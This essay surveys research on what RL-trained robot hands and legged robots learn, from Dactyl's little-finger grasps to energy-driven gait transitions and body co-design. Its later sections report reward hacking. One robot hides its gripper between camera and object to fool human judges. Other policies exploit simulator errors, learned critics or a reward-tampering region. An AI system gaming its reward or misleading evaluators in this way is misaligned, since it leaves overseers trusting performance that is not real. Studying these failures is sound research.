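Finger independence is a good candidate for explaining the unusual grasps. *Evolution, biomechanics, and neurobiology converge to explain selective finger motor control* (Xu, Mawase and Schieber, 2024) reviews experiments in which people try to move one finger while researchers measure how much the others move. The thumb and index finger are the most independent, and the ring finger is the least. *Variable and Asymmetric Range of Enslaving* measured 13 young adults and found that the index finger was more independent than the little finger over almost the whole range of movement.

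Human fingers tend to move together partly for mechanical reasons. Skin and soft tissue join neighbouring fingers, bands of tissue link their tendons, and some forearm muscles pull on several fingers at once. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, researchers bent a person's relaxed finger at the knuckle, and the other fingers moved almost as much as when the person bent that finger deliberately.

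The nervous system adds to this, because many of the nerve cells that drive one finger's muscles also drive those of other fingers. When people press with one finger, the others press a little too, even when the muscles involved each act on a single finger. A few days of practice reduce the effect, which also suggests that it does not all come from the tissues. An independent index finger is well suited to the usual human pinch, in which the tips of the thumb and index finger meet while the other fingers stay out of the way.

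The Shadow hand has none of these couplings between fingers. Each independent motion has its own motor and pair of tendons. Dactyl's simulator turned the joints directly, so a command to the little finger could affect the ring finger only through the block. The explanation from the robot's build is stronger when it includes this independence, because the Shadow hand copies the mobility of the human little finger without the muscles and nerves that make that finger harder to use alone.

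The human habit is also less fixed than the comparison with Dactyl suggests. Key and colleagues put pressure sensors on the non-dominant hands of nine experienced makers of stone tools, who use that hand to hold the stone while the other strikes it. Depending on the kind of work, the tip of the little finger bore a load in 63 to 88 per cent of the recorded actions, compared with 64 to 90 per cent for the index fingertip and only 20 to 51 per cent for the middle fingertip. Steadying a stone against blows is very different from turning a small block, but the result shows that people shift work to the little finger when a task calls for a wide, firm grip. Part of Dactyl's preference might likewise come from the size of its block and how it sat on the palm.

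### The locked wrist

The closest thing to an experiment on Dactyl's build came when Andrychowicz and colleagues locked one of its wrist joints. They did so because the most common failure on the real hand was dropping the block while tilting the wrist down, and the joint that makes this movement also broke more often than any other. With the joint locked, Dactyl seemed to handle the block more deliberately.

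The locked version also did better on hardware. Over ten trials, its median was 28.5 consecutive rotations, compared with 13 for the main policy, and its worst trial reached 9, compared with 1. In simulation the two were nearly identical, with averages of 44 and 43. Removing a joint can't raise manipulability, so the improvement on the real hand didn't come from giving the fingertips more freedom to move. It probably came from preventing the policy from using a movement that the simulator modelled badly.

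The difference measured on hardware is weak evidence at best. The two sets of trials overlap considerably, and a simple rank test suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six. The team also ran the trials at different times, and repairs in between sometimes changed the robot.

More fundamentally, locking the wrist is a poor test of the little-finger explanation, because the wrist carries all the fingers together and the little finger keeps the same advantage over the others. The locked-wrist version also started from the main policy's weights and could have inherited its behavior. The description "more deliberately" is an impression from watching, not based on a count of which fingers did the holding.

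Researchers could test this directly by locking the palm joint of the little finger, training from random weights with perhaps 20 different seeds, and comparing the results with 20 runs in which the joint is free. The simulator records every contact, so they could count how often each finger opposes the thumb in a precision grasp. If the little finger's share fell to that of its neighbours when the joint was locked, the joint would be the cause. If it stayed high, a more likely cause would be the finger's position at the edge of the palm, where it has room to move. If the favoured finger changed from seed to seed even with the joint free, there would be no stable preference to explain. Andrychowicz and colleagues show one seed per setting in their comparisons of training, so those comparisons don't rule this out.

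The angle of the lock would matter, because the little finger would be an ordinary finger at 0 degrees but would permanently face the thumb at 45 degrees. It would also be useful to lock the joint only after training. That would measure how much the finished policy relies on the joint, whereas retraining with the joint locked would show whether the joint led to the preference.

Without randomisation, Dactyl's training took about 1.5 hours on OpenAI's machines, so 40 runs would take only about 60 hours. Training with randomisation is much slower, but it would be worth repeating a few runs with it in case it changes which finger the policy tends to use.

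### A hand that walks on unequal fingers

Kazemipour and colleagues' September 2026 study of a crawling hand from ETH Zurich comes closer to such an experiment. They kept the hand the same, changed the reward, and trained every version with twelve random seeds. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, as ScienceAlert notes.

The robot is a right hand made by WUJI, with four driven joints in each finger. It weighs 738 grams, and the equipment on its back adds another 80. Most legged robots have left and right sides that mirror each other, and designers often use this symmetry, for instance by training on mirrored copies of the robot's experience. This works only if mirroring the robot's states and actions leaves the reward unchanged. A hand with four unequal fingers and a thumb off to one side has no such symmetry, so the policy has to learn separately what each finger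 should do.

Kazemipour and colleagues put the hand's shape into the reward. They first let the simulated hand settle into a resting stance and recorded where each fingertip ended up relative to the palm. The footprint term then penalises each fingertip for straying from its own recorded position:

footprint = Σ (pⱼ − pⱼ\*)ᵀ W (pⱼ − pⱼ\*), summed over the five fingertips

Here pⱼ is the current position of fingertip j, pⱼ\* is its recorded position, and W weights movement forwards or backwards by 0.25 and movement sideways or up and down by 1. For one finger, the term is 0.25x² + y² + z². A fingertip that strays 2 cm forwards adds the same penalty as one that strays 1 cm sideways, so the fingertips can step along the direction of travel with less penalty. The reward includes the sum of these terms multiplied by −30.

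Two smaller terms shape the steps. The lift term favours a stepping rate that rises from 1 to 3.5 steps a second as the commanded speed increases, and the direction term penalises swinging a raised finger against the direction of travel.

The team compared seven reward settings. These were the full reward, four versions that dropped the footprint term, the lift term, the direction term, or both lift and direction, and two versions of a standard reward for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. One ANYmal-D version used the published weights and the other was retuned for the hand. For the retuning, the team tried 24 random sets of weights and tested the best three further. It had also used six of the twelve final seeds to select the retuned weights, so any resulting bias would favour the ANYmal-D reward.

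With the full reward, the simulated hand moved 0.65 cm per second faster on average than with the retuned four-legged reward (95 per cent interval 0.26 to 1.02). It was faster in ten of the twelve seeds, and in the other two, chance outweighed the effect of the reward. Removing the footprint term slowed the hand by 0.79 cm per second. The tests showed no clear effect of the lift or direction terms on speed. For comparison, the physical hand averaged 9.3 cm per second on a mat.

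The reward also changed how the fingers touched the ground. Kazemipour and colleagues counted an episode as using all five fingers if every fingertip touched down at least three times and spent at least 5 per cent of the episode in contact. By this count, the retuned four-legged reward did slightly better on average than the full reward, though the difference is uncertain. But in all twelve seeds, the hand trained with the four-legged reward stood on the nail side of its fingers, instead of the pads, more than the hand trained with the full reward. When nail-side contact was excluded, the full reward did better by 35 percentage points.

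The footprint term brought more fingers into use but also tilted the average contact 8.8 degrees towards the nail side. Removing the direction term, which the designers had added to help, raised five-finger use by 31 percentage points. They kept that term in the published reward because the policies on the physical hand had been trained with it.

These results suggest that a learned gait is hard to predict from the body alone. All seven settings used the same hand, simulator, starting conditions and network inputs, but they produced different speeds and ways of planting the fingers. The footprint term also makes the effects of build and reward hard to separate, because the designers took its five target positions from the hand's stance. A gait that keeps each finger near its resting place fits the hand's anatomy partly because it receives more reward.

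The physical hand's uneven steering may not come from its anatomy alone. The hand drifted to the right, and its right turns grew with the command while its left turns levelled off, although training had used equal commands in both directions, up to about 26 degrees a second each way. Kazemipour and colleagues don't give a cause. The hand's lopsided shape could explain the steering, but uneven motors, an off-centre load or a one-sided gait that training happened to find could all look the same from above. The drift did not depend on which way the hand was facing at the start, which makes a sloping floor a less likely cause. Testing policies from other seeds would help to narrow it down. If some of them drifted left on the same hand, the shape of the fingers could not be the whole cause.

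The effect of the fingers' build is easier to see in the failures. A separate policy got the fallen hand back on its fingertips in 21 of 25 trials. In the other four, the fingers caught on one another.

The same fingers also learned other tasks when trained with different rewards. One fingertip learned to press arrow keys while the other fingers held the hand up, and it hit the correct key 29 times out of 32. The hand also learned to push a small cube to within 17 mm of its target on average.

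### A symmetric hand

In *Nature Communications* in January 2026, Gao, Billard and colleagues at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute in Lausanne, described a robotic hand without this asymmetry. According to EPFL's *Reversible, detachable robotic hand redefines dexterity*, it has up to six identical fingers, any of which can pair up in a thumb-like pinch. Its palm and back are interchangeable, and Science News' *This detached hand robot has a thing for skittering on its fingertips* (2026) reports that the fingers can bend backwards. The hand can detach from its arm, crawl to an object and carry it under its palm or on its back. With five fingers, it can reproduce most human grasps.

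The designers used an algorithm to choose the number of fingers. Popular Science's *This robot hand can detach from its arm and crawl around* reports that going from three fingers to five made crawling more efficient, with diminishing returns after that, because each finger adds weight and can collide with the others. Manipulability doesn't account for weight or collisions, which is another reason not to equate more joints with better performance.

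A symmetric hand would be a good place to look for preferences that the body cannot explain. If two fingers are identical and sit in matching positions, any grasp that uses one has a mirror-image grasp that uses the other and works equally well for a mirror-image task, so symmetry leaves more solutions open. If a policy always favoured one finger, that preference would have to come from the task, small manufacturing differences or chance in training.

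The published gaits don't show what RL would do with such a hand. Kazemipour and colleagues describe them as cyclic gaits from a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidates and repeatedly varies and combines the best. The EPFL and ETH hands differ in body, method and objective, so we can't tell which difference matters by comparing how they crawl.

### How much one body leaves open

A hand's build is most useful for predicting what the hand will not do. Shaw and colleagues had a person steer several robot hands through a set of grasps, so the results did not depend on a learned controller. The Allegro hand could not hold chopsticks in a tripod grasp or a wooden cylinder between two fingers like a cigarette, because its fingers do not move sideways when extended. The LEAP hand could do both. A designer could safely predict that no amount of training would give the Allegro hand either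 grasp.

The hand's build is much less useful for predicting which of its possible grasps training will find. The Shadow hand's thumb can work with any combination of the four fingers, which makes 15 possible sets of opposing fingers before counting where on the block each one goes. An extra joint may make the sets that include the little finger easier to use, but it doesn't rule out the others, and Dactyl's grasps ranged from two fingertips to all five. On the peg task, the same kind of hand also used different grips depending on its earlier practice and reward.

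Andrychowicz and colleagues also found this explanation only after they had seen Dactyl's preference for the little finger. If Dactyl had favoured its index finger, they could just as easily have cited the Shadow hand's close resemblance to a human hand, which is its maker's stated aim. The extra joint is still the best single explanation available, and a designer who knew of it before training would have had some reason to expect Dactyl to favour the little finger. That designer could have been only modestly confident, though, and could not have estimated the odds from the joint table alone.

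## Do learned gaits follow from the mechanics of the body?

Legged robots allow a stronger test of prediction than robot hands do. OpenAI's team explained Dactyl's use of its little finger only after seeing it. With a legged robot, researchers can use mechanics to calculate how much work each gait takes at a given speed before they train a controller. They can then check whether training finds the one that takes the least work.

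A gait is a pattern of footfalls. In a four-legged walk, the feet land one at a time. In a trot, the feet in each diagonal pair land together, and in a pace, the two feet on the same side land together. In a bound, the front pair and the hind pair alternate, and in a pronk, all four feet land at once.

### Cost of transport and the Froude number

Cost of transport is the energy a body uses per unit of weight and distance:

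CoT = E / (mgd) = P / (mgv)

Here E is energy, m is mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), d is distance, P is average power and v is speed. The units cancel, so a robot and a horse can be compared on the same scale. A 12 kg robot that uses 30 joules per metre has a cost of transport of 30 / (12 × 9.81), or about 0.25. Some researchers count only the work of pushing and others also count braking, so comparisons are safest within a single paper.

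The Froude number compares speed with leg length L:

Fr = v² / (gL)

When a body moving at speed v pivots over a straight leg of length L, the hip follows an arc and needs a downward acceleration of v²/L at the top. Only gravity pulls the body down, so the foot would leave the ground if the Froude number, Fr = v²/(gL), exceeded 1. Walkers usually change to a run well before that, and Fr = 0.5 is a common rule of thumb for the switch. A robot with a 0.3 m leg reaches Fr = 0.5 at √(0.5 × 9.81 × 0.3), or about 1.2 m/s, and a person with a 0.9 m leg reaches it at about 2.1 m/s.

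### A minimal model that walks and runs

Srinivasan and Ruina (2006), in *Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running*, asked which gaits mechanics alone would favour. They reduced a person to a point mass on two weightless legs without springs. Each leg could lengthen, shorten and push along its own length, and only one foot could touch the ground at a time. A computer searched for the leg forces and starting motion that minimised the positive work needed to travel a given distance.

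To get a sensible answer, Srinivasan and Ruina capped the model's leg length and ran the search separately for each combination of speed and step length. Unlimited leg length would let the model roll along like a huge wheel. If step length were not fixed, the model could take tiny steps, which would use almost no energy because swinging a weightless leg takes none. With no required speed, it would use the least energy by standing still.

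At low speeds, the gait that used the least energy was a walk in which the body swings over a straight leg. At high speeds it was a bouncing run, and in between it was a pendular run, which combines a straight-legged swing with a moment of flight. At a given speed, searches from different starting guesses converged on the same gait.

The reason is fairly simple. A leg does no work while its length stays fixed or while it carries no force, so the cheapest gaits consist of swinging and flying, with all the work squeezed into brief pushes. Suppose a runner covers a step of length d entirely in flight. The body falls for half of the flight time d/v and lands with a downward speed of gd/(2v). The leg has to replace the energy of that vertical motion, ½m(gd/2v)². Dividing by mgd, and writing D for step length divided by leg length, gives

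CoT of running = D / (8 Fr).

For walking, the work goes into redirecting the body from one arc to the next. When steps are short, Srinivasan and Ruina's formula reduces to

CoT of walking ≈ D × Fr / 8.

Running therefore takes about 1/Fr² times as much energy as walking. It takes 16 times as much at Fr = 0.25 and the same amount at Fr = 1. With longer steps, the two gaits become equal at a lower Froude number. People switch from walking to running at a Froude number of about 0.42, close to the point where walking stops being the gait that uses the least energy in the model. For the robot with a 0.3 m leg, a Froude number of 0.42 corresponds to a speed of 1.1 m/s.

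The pendular run is the more impressive prediction because the model produced it before anyone had looked for it. People seem to use it little, but four years later *Inverted pendular running* (Usherwood, 2010) reported it in birds, between their walk and their run.

This is a good record for a model with no adjustable constants. But the model has no knees and only two legs, so it can't distinguish a trot from a pace.

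### Paying for energy in the reward

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested the energy idea with RL on the A1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree that weighs about 12 kg. The reward at each step was

r = −20|vₓ − v\*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04P + 20v\*,

where vₓ is forward speed, v\* is the target speed, v_y is sideways speed, ω is the turning rate and P is the total power of the motors. The last term is a bonus for not having fallen. No term depends on the order in which the feet land.

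The team trained separate policies for three target speeds. The robot learned to walk at the lowest speed, trot at the middle one and bounce at the highest, with all four feet landing at roughly the same time. The physical robot used the same footfall patterns.

Fu and colleagues also used a conventional controller to make the simulated robot walk, trot and bounce over a range of speeds. Walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting at medium speeds, and bouncing at high speeds. Each learned gait was the one that used the least energy at its speed, so a designer with these measurements could have predicted all three.

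They compared the robot's Froude numbers with those at which animals change gait:

| Target speed | Learned gait | A1 | Sheep | Horses | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 0.059 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 0.316 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 1.110 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 1.73 |

The match with sheep is weaker than it looks because the animal figures mark the boundaries between gaits, while the robot's figures come from speeds that the team chose. Finding where the robot would switch gaits would require policies trained at many closely spaced speeds, not just three.

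Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet rapidly in every case. But when Fu and colleagues kept the term and trained on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits. The successful policies had trained on slightly uneven ground. A single policy trained for all speeds learned only to walk and trot, even though trotting wastes energy at high speed. Fu and colleagues got all three gaits into one policy by first training it to copy the three separate policies. Later work needed less help. *Discovery of skill switching criteria for learning agile quadruped locomotion* (2025) cites a single energy-minimising policy that moves between walking, trotting and a trot with moments of flight.

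*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the energy term more cleanly. It trained the Unitree Go2 to follow speed commands over rough ground, with 12 seeds for each version. With an energy penalty, the robot learned to trot, with an average cost of transport of 0.28 on flat ground. Without the penalty, it learned to bound, with a cost of transport of 1.18. The body, simulator and task were the same in both versions, as they were when changes to the reward altered the crawling hand's gait.

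Penalising energy use didn't guarantee an efficient gait. When Kordos and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the limits on joint torque, joint speed and similar quantities, their measure of energy use rose to 1.53. The policy exploited errors in the simulator and exceeded the most frequently violated of those limits in 53 per cent of steps. Calculating the most efficient gait predicts little about how a policy will move if it can exploit simulator errors to appear more efficient, or if training has not optimised it well.

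### Avoiding falls

In *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024) propose that animals and robots change gait mainly to avoid falling. They call a state viable if some series of actions from it avoids a fall. Computing all viable states is usually impractical for a legged robot, so they used substitutes, such as the strongest sideways push the robot could withstand and how much its stride timing varied.

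Their controller for the A1 gives each leg an oscillator, a repeating signal that drives the foot through its cycle. The phase θᵢ of leg i changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ rⱼ wᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − φᵢⱼ).

The designers supplied the rhythm, and a neural network trained with PPO from random weights sets its frequency ωᵢ and influences rⱼ, the size of each leg's swing. A coupling term pulls each pair of legs towards a chosen lag φᵢⱼ, with strength wᵢⱼ. The designers can force a particular gait by choosing the lags, or leave the network to coordinate the legs by setting every wᵢⱼ to zero.

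Shafiee and colleagues forced the robot to walk or trot at different speeds on flat ground. Above a certain speed, trotting used less energy and was steadier. This fits either explanation, and since they imposed both gaits, it doesn't show that training would have produced the switch from walking to trotting.

They then removed the coupling and trained the robot to cross eight gaps, 14 to 20 cm wide, separated by 14 cm platforms. It trotted up to the gaps and pronked across them. The cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93 and the peak forces on the feet also rose, but the strides became more regular. When the team restricted the robot to a single gait, it crossed 48 per cent of the gaps when walking, 25 per cent when bounding and 13 per cent when trotting. A real A1 also switched from trot to pronk to cross four gaps up to 30 cm wide.

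Shafiee and colleagues trained 64 further policies, one for every combination of four possible weights on each of viability, energy and peak force. The best, with a high weight on viability and low weights on the other two, crossed 99.25 per cent of gaps. With no weight on viability, the robot stood still. This is not strong support for their explanation, because the viability term in this task rewarded forward progress, and without it the robot had no reward for moving. The minimal biped would also stand still if nobody fixed its speed.

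### Telling the two explanations apart

The rise in energy use at the gaps doesn't rule out the energy explanation either, because it compares trotting on flat ground with pronking over gaps. A test of the explanation would compare different gaits over the same gaps. Pronking over a gap could use more energy than trotting on flat ground and still use less than any other way of crossing that gap.

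In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) trained one policy to use 11 imposed gaits on slopes, stairs, gaps and other terrain, and measured how much energy each gait used. Bounds and gallops used the least energy over wide gaps. When they trained a second network to choose gaits for low power, it switched from a walk or trot to a bounding gait as the robot approached a gap. Training for low power can therefore produce the kind of switch that Shafiee and colleagues attribute to avoiding falls.

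On easier ground, avoiding falls was not enough to produce the ordinary gaits. Without the energy terms in its reward, Fu and colleagues' robot was still rewarded for staying upright and moving at the target speed, but it tapped its feet. Kordos and colleagues' robot bounded, and it reached harder terrain than the version that trotted.

For robots, the two explanations are largely compatible. The need to stay upright rules out some gaits, and energy use helps determine which of the rest the robot learns. Energy use has a large effect on level ground, where many gaits are safe, but few gaits can cross a row of gaps, so there the terrain mostly determines the gait. Falling matters even when the reward has no term for it, because a fall usually ends the episode and forfeits all later reward.

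Evidence from animals suggests that saving energy does not fully explain changes of gait. Shafiee and colleagues review studies in which horses switched from trot to gallop at a speed where galloping used more energy but reduced peak forces. In a study of nine species, stride regularity predicted gait changes better than energy use did.

A cleaner test on a robot would change the energy penalty in the reward without changing how easily the robot falls. Researchers could, for example, increase the penalty for work done by the knee motors, which would alter which gait has the lowest penalty without changing the physics. If the speed at which the robot switches gaits changed after retraining, energy would be driving the switch. Random pushes during training would test whether the risk of falling drives it instead, since they make falls more likely while the energy penalty stays the same. Both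 tests need a network that is free to coordinate the legs, because imposed gaits can show which gait is better but not which one training would find.

### How detailed the predictions can be

Mechanics predicts the class of a gait better than its details. *16 Ways to Gallop* (Alqaham, Cheng and Gan, 2025) calculated the motion that uses the least energy for many kinds of gallop in a model of the A1 robot. Gallops with no moment of flight in each stride used the least energy at lower speeds, and gallops with two used the least at higher speeds. The order in which the feet landed, either in a circle round the body (a rotary gallop) or crossing over between front and back (a transverse gallop), made no fundamental difference to energy use. A designer who expected an energy-saving robot to gallop could therefore predict the number of flight phases, but not the footfall order.

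Even the class of gait is uncertain when two gaits have nearly the same cost. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports costs for RL policies restricted to one gait each. At 0.5 m/s, the cost was 1.09 for trotting and 1.49 for pronking. At 1.5 m/s, it was 1.07 for trotting and 1.04 for pronking, a difference of about 3 per cent. Small errors in modelling the motors could change which gait has the lower cost at that speed. This may be one reason the Go2 trotted in tests at up to 1.6 m/s, while the A1, a robot of similar size, bounced at 1.5 m/s.

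Training can also miss the most energy-efficient gait. Bellegarda and Ijspeert found that trotting was the most efficient of their 11 gaits in only about a quarter of the combinations of speed and terrain, yet RL usually produces a trot when it trains a controller for fairly flat ground. They also trained a version with no imposed gait. It had the smoothest joint motion in most conditions, but it was usually not the best on the other measures they compared, even though it was free to use any of the others' footfall patterns. Their explanation is that such policies can get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

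The robot in *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025), modelled on the slab-shaped TARS from the film *Interstellar*, can roll by using its legs as the spokes of a wheel. Equations predicted a rolling motion that closely matched the hardware's. But PPO didn't learn to roll, even after extensive reward tuning, until the designers added joint constraints and guidance on posture and contact. At low speeds, PPO also found a diagonal pace and a "frog hop" that the equations didn't include. The designers therefore couldn't tell from the equations whether training would find the rolling gait or what other gaits it might find.

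None of these calculations gives the angle of each joint through a stride. Designers still have to run the trained policy to find those angles, and they have to inspect it to find internal phases like those researchers have found in a learned running cycle.

### Changing the body as well as the controller

The most direct way to test whether gait follows from the body is to change the body. Most research on learned locomotion keeps the body fixed, but some studies let an algorithm design both the body and the controller. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) used reinforcement learning to learn the lengths and widths of a simulated robot's limbs along with the weights of its network. Each limb dimension could vary by up to 75 per cent from the original.

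On gentle terrain, a two-legged walker with its original body learned to skip. With an adjustable body, it developed thinner legs, most of them longer, and hopped on them as if on springs. The two gaits were very different but scored almost the same on the measure used in training, with 347 for skipping and 359 for hopping. On harder terrain, the walker with the adjustable body solved the task in under 1,400 rounds of training, while the one with the fixed body took just under 4,600.

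These descriptions come from a single representative run of each kind, and Ha notes that another seed may produce a different body and policy. Because the body and controller changed together, the hop could also be partly due to chance in training. Training new controllers on the new body, with its design held fixed, would separate the body's effect from chance.

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues started with 576 simulated bodies in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021) and trained a controller for each with PPO. Their program then repeatedly picked four bodies, copied the best with a random change to its limbs or joints, and trained a new controller for the copy. Each run covered about 4,000 bodies. Some runs took place on flat ground, some on hills, steps and rubble, and some on rough ground with a box to push.

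The team took the ten best bodies from each setting and trained new controllers from scratch on eight other tasks, with five seeds per task. Bodies that had evolved while pushing boxes on rough ground did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. They also used less energy, although they had not been selected for it. Because the controllers were relearned each time, the advantage must have come from the bodies.

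This is strong evidence that a body affects how well a controller can learn. It is weaker evidence about whether a designer could predict the gait, because the comparison measured reward and energy use rather than footfalls. Even on flat ground, some evolved bodies moved by repeatedly falling forwards and others crawled like lizards.

*FreeMusco* (2025) comes closer to linking a specific change in the body to a change of gait. It describes controllers for simulated characters with muscles, trained without recorded motions. The ordinary humanoid moved on two legs. Another, with arms 1.2 times as long and legs 0.7 times as long, roughly the proportions of a chimpanzee, adopted a trot-like gait on all fours, although its starting and target poses were both upright. A designer could plausibly have predicted this change from the proportions, but not the exact ratio at which it would occur.

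Several 2026 studies use many bodies, usually with one shared policy to save computing time. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a single policy that reads a description of the robot and controls machines with two, three or four legs, including some not in its training set. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) had already found that such policies cope better with new bodies when trained on more bodies. So the relation between body and control must be regular enough for a network to learn, even if no one can yet write it down.

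Boekel, Ding and Della Santina (2026), in *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots*, trained a shared policy on many versions of Dogger, a four-legged robot with adjustable legs and knee springs. They then held the policy fixed while an optimiser picked different bodies for inspection and for carrying a load. On hardware, these bodies reduced the cost of transport by 18.6 and 35.7 per cent respectively.

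*Rapid co-design of Buoyancy-assisted robots for Challenging Locomotion using Gaussian Evolutionary Specialists* (2026) reports that a single policy shared across different robot bodies tends to settle on one strategy for all of them. If two robots trained this way move alike, the cause may be the shared policy rather than similar mechanics, which makes it harder to tell whether gait follows from the body. To counter this tendency, the paper trains several specialist policies, each for its own range of bodies.

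A simple experiment based on the Froude number would avoid this problem. If a robot changes gait at Fr = 0.5, doubling its leg length from 0.3 to 0.6 m should raise the switching speed from about 1.2 to 1.7 m/s. Researchers could train separate policies from scratch for each leg length, at closely spaced speeds and with many seeds, using a reward that penalizes energy use. They would also need to scale the limb masses and motors so that the longer-legged robot was strong enough to run. If the switching speed stayed at 1.2 m/s, the gait would depend on something not included in this theory.

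## Can designers foresee or steer which solution training will find?

Designers who penalise energy use can often predict what type of gait a legged robot will learn, because they can work out from mechanics which gait uses the least energy. Rewards for robot hands rarely favour one grasp as clearly, so designers have to guess which of many well-rewarded grasps training will find. If they want a particular grasp, they have to change the reward, the available movements, the starting points or the order of training.

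### What Dactyl's reward leaves open

As described earlier, Andrychowicz and colleagues rewarded Dactyl at each step for reducing d, the block's angle from its target:

r = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

Over a whole attempt, every intermediate angle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel:

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) = d₀ − dₜ

Turning a block from 90 degrees (1.57 radians) away to exactly the target orientation therefore earns a reward of 1.57, plus the bonus of 5. Dactyl received the bonus once the block was within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, so the total is between 6.17 and 6.57. The reward doesn't depend on which fingers turn the block, so a tripod grasp and a pinch with the little finger earn the same amount.

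Discounting changes this only slightly. Dactyl's discount factor was 0.998 per 80-millisecond step, so turning the block half a radian the wrong way and bringing it back a second later lowers the total discounted reward by about 0.01.

Speed and the risk of a drop matter much more. Suppose the hand takes two seconds per goal, receives a reward of about 6.2 for each, and reaches all 50 goals that an episode allows. The discounted total is about 111. Dropping the block during the first goal loses all of that and adds the penalty of 20, so each extra percentage point of drop risk lowers the expected total by about 1.3. Finishing the first goal a second sooner raises the total by about 2.8, because every later reward also arrives sooner. On these assumptions, saving that second offsets roughly two percentage points of extra drop risk.

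A designer could use this calculation to predict how hastily the hand will move. Predicting which fingers it will use would also require knowing how fast and how secure each grasp is in the simulator, which nobody knows before trying them. If two grasps are about equally good, the one training settles on can depend on chance. Early random movements improve one grasp first, training makes that grasp more likely, and the hand then tries the other less often.

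Designers can avoid uncertainty about the final grasp by writing it into the reward. *Dexterous Pre-grasp Manipulation for Human-like Functional Categorical Grasping* (2023) trained a human-like hand from scratch to reach a specified grasp, such as one suited to using a tool. Training took under three hours on one computer and used no demonstrations. The controller still had to learn how to push and turn the object until that grasp became possible.

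### Rewards met in unintended ways

A more detailed reward gives designers more control but also more chances to make mistakes. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. The arm never learned the full task when only a finished stack earned a reward. The designers therefore kept a reward of 1 for a finished stack and added smaller rewards for earlier stages, such as 0.125 for reaching the first brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table.

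Several versions failed in ways the designers hadn't expected. In one, the arm learned a grasp that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to earn the stacking reward. In a third, it flipped the brick over, because the designers had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Presumably, flipping the brick raised that point without a proper lift.

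These failures are easy to explain afterwards. A designer might have caught the second in advance by writing out the reward for each step of a successful stack. The third is harder to catch this way because the formula looks right until someone considers a brick in an unusual position.

Designers can ask people to judge the behaviour instead of writing a reward formula, but training can then find behaviour that only looks right to the judges. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system in which a person watches pairs of short video clips and picks the better one. A model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges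 estimate depth.

A similar problem has appeared with automatic judges. *CriticHack* (2026) studies policies that train on scores from Robometer, a learned model that rates camera images of a robot at work. In one stacking task, training on these scores made the policy stack the wrong object more often. The remedy was to copy the simulator's state, return every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, and score the resulting image instead. Three training runs with this reward ended with no wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent. These policies were already partly trained, so they are only a parallel to learning from scratch.

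*CriticHack* also tested the revised reward before training on it, and this result is more useful for prediction. Among the initial policy's attempts, the reward scored wrong-object stacks below successful ones, and further training did not amplify the error. This kind of check takes little effort, but it only covers mistakes that the initial policy already makes. A policy with random weights makes hardly any recognisable attempts at stacking, so a designer starting from one could not run the check until training was under way.

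Training may not find a loophole even when designers know it exists. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) added one to a simulated reaching task by marking out a region where the arm could tamper with its own reward. Random movements were very unlikely to keep the arm there long enough to reveal the benefit, but the algorithm consistently discovered the loophole whenever the target in one of the episodes happened to fall inside the region. To predict an exploit, designers therefore need to know that it exists and estimate whether training will find it.

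*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 firsthand accounts of such surprises from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. The collection shows that unexpected solutions continue to appear in modern systems, but it can't show how common they are, because people remember and submit the striking cases.

### Errors in simulated contact

Training searches for whatever strategy scores best in the simulator, including strategies that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose 1,000 strategies would work equally well on a real robot, but their simulator scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The strategy that scores best in simulation will, on average, score 3.2σ too high, compared with 1.5σ if there are only 10 strategies. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to end on a strategy that depends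 on a simulator error.

Many such mistakes arise in simulating contact. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces one in PhysX, a widely used physics engine. In one simulated episode, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. In a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and it flew out, although no part of the robot was touching it.

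The cause was a fixed threshold in the calculation of distances between shapes. Some pieces of the basket's thin wall were so small that they fell below this threshold, which made PhysX calculate a false overlap between the can and the wall. The median false overlap was 21.5 mm, when the surfaces were actually about 15 mm apart. PhysX removes an overlap by pushing the objects apart within one 4-millisecond step, which for 21.5 mm requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second. A can launched straight up at that speed would rise about 1.5 metres.

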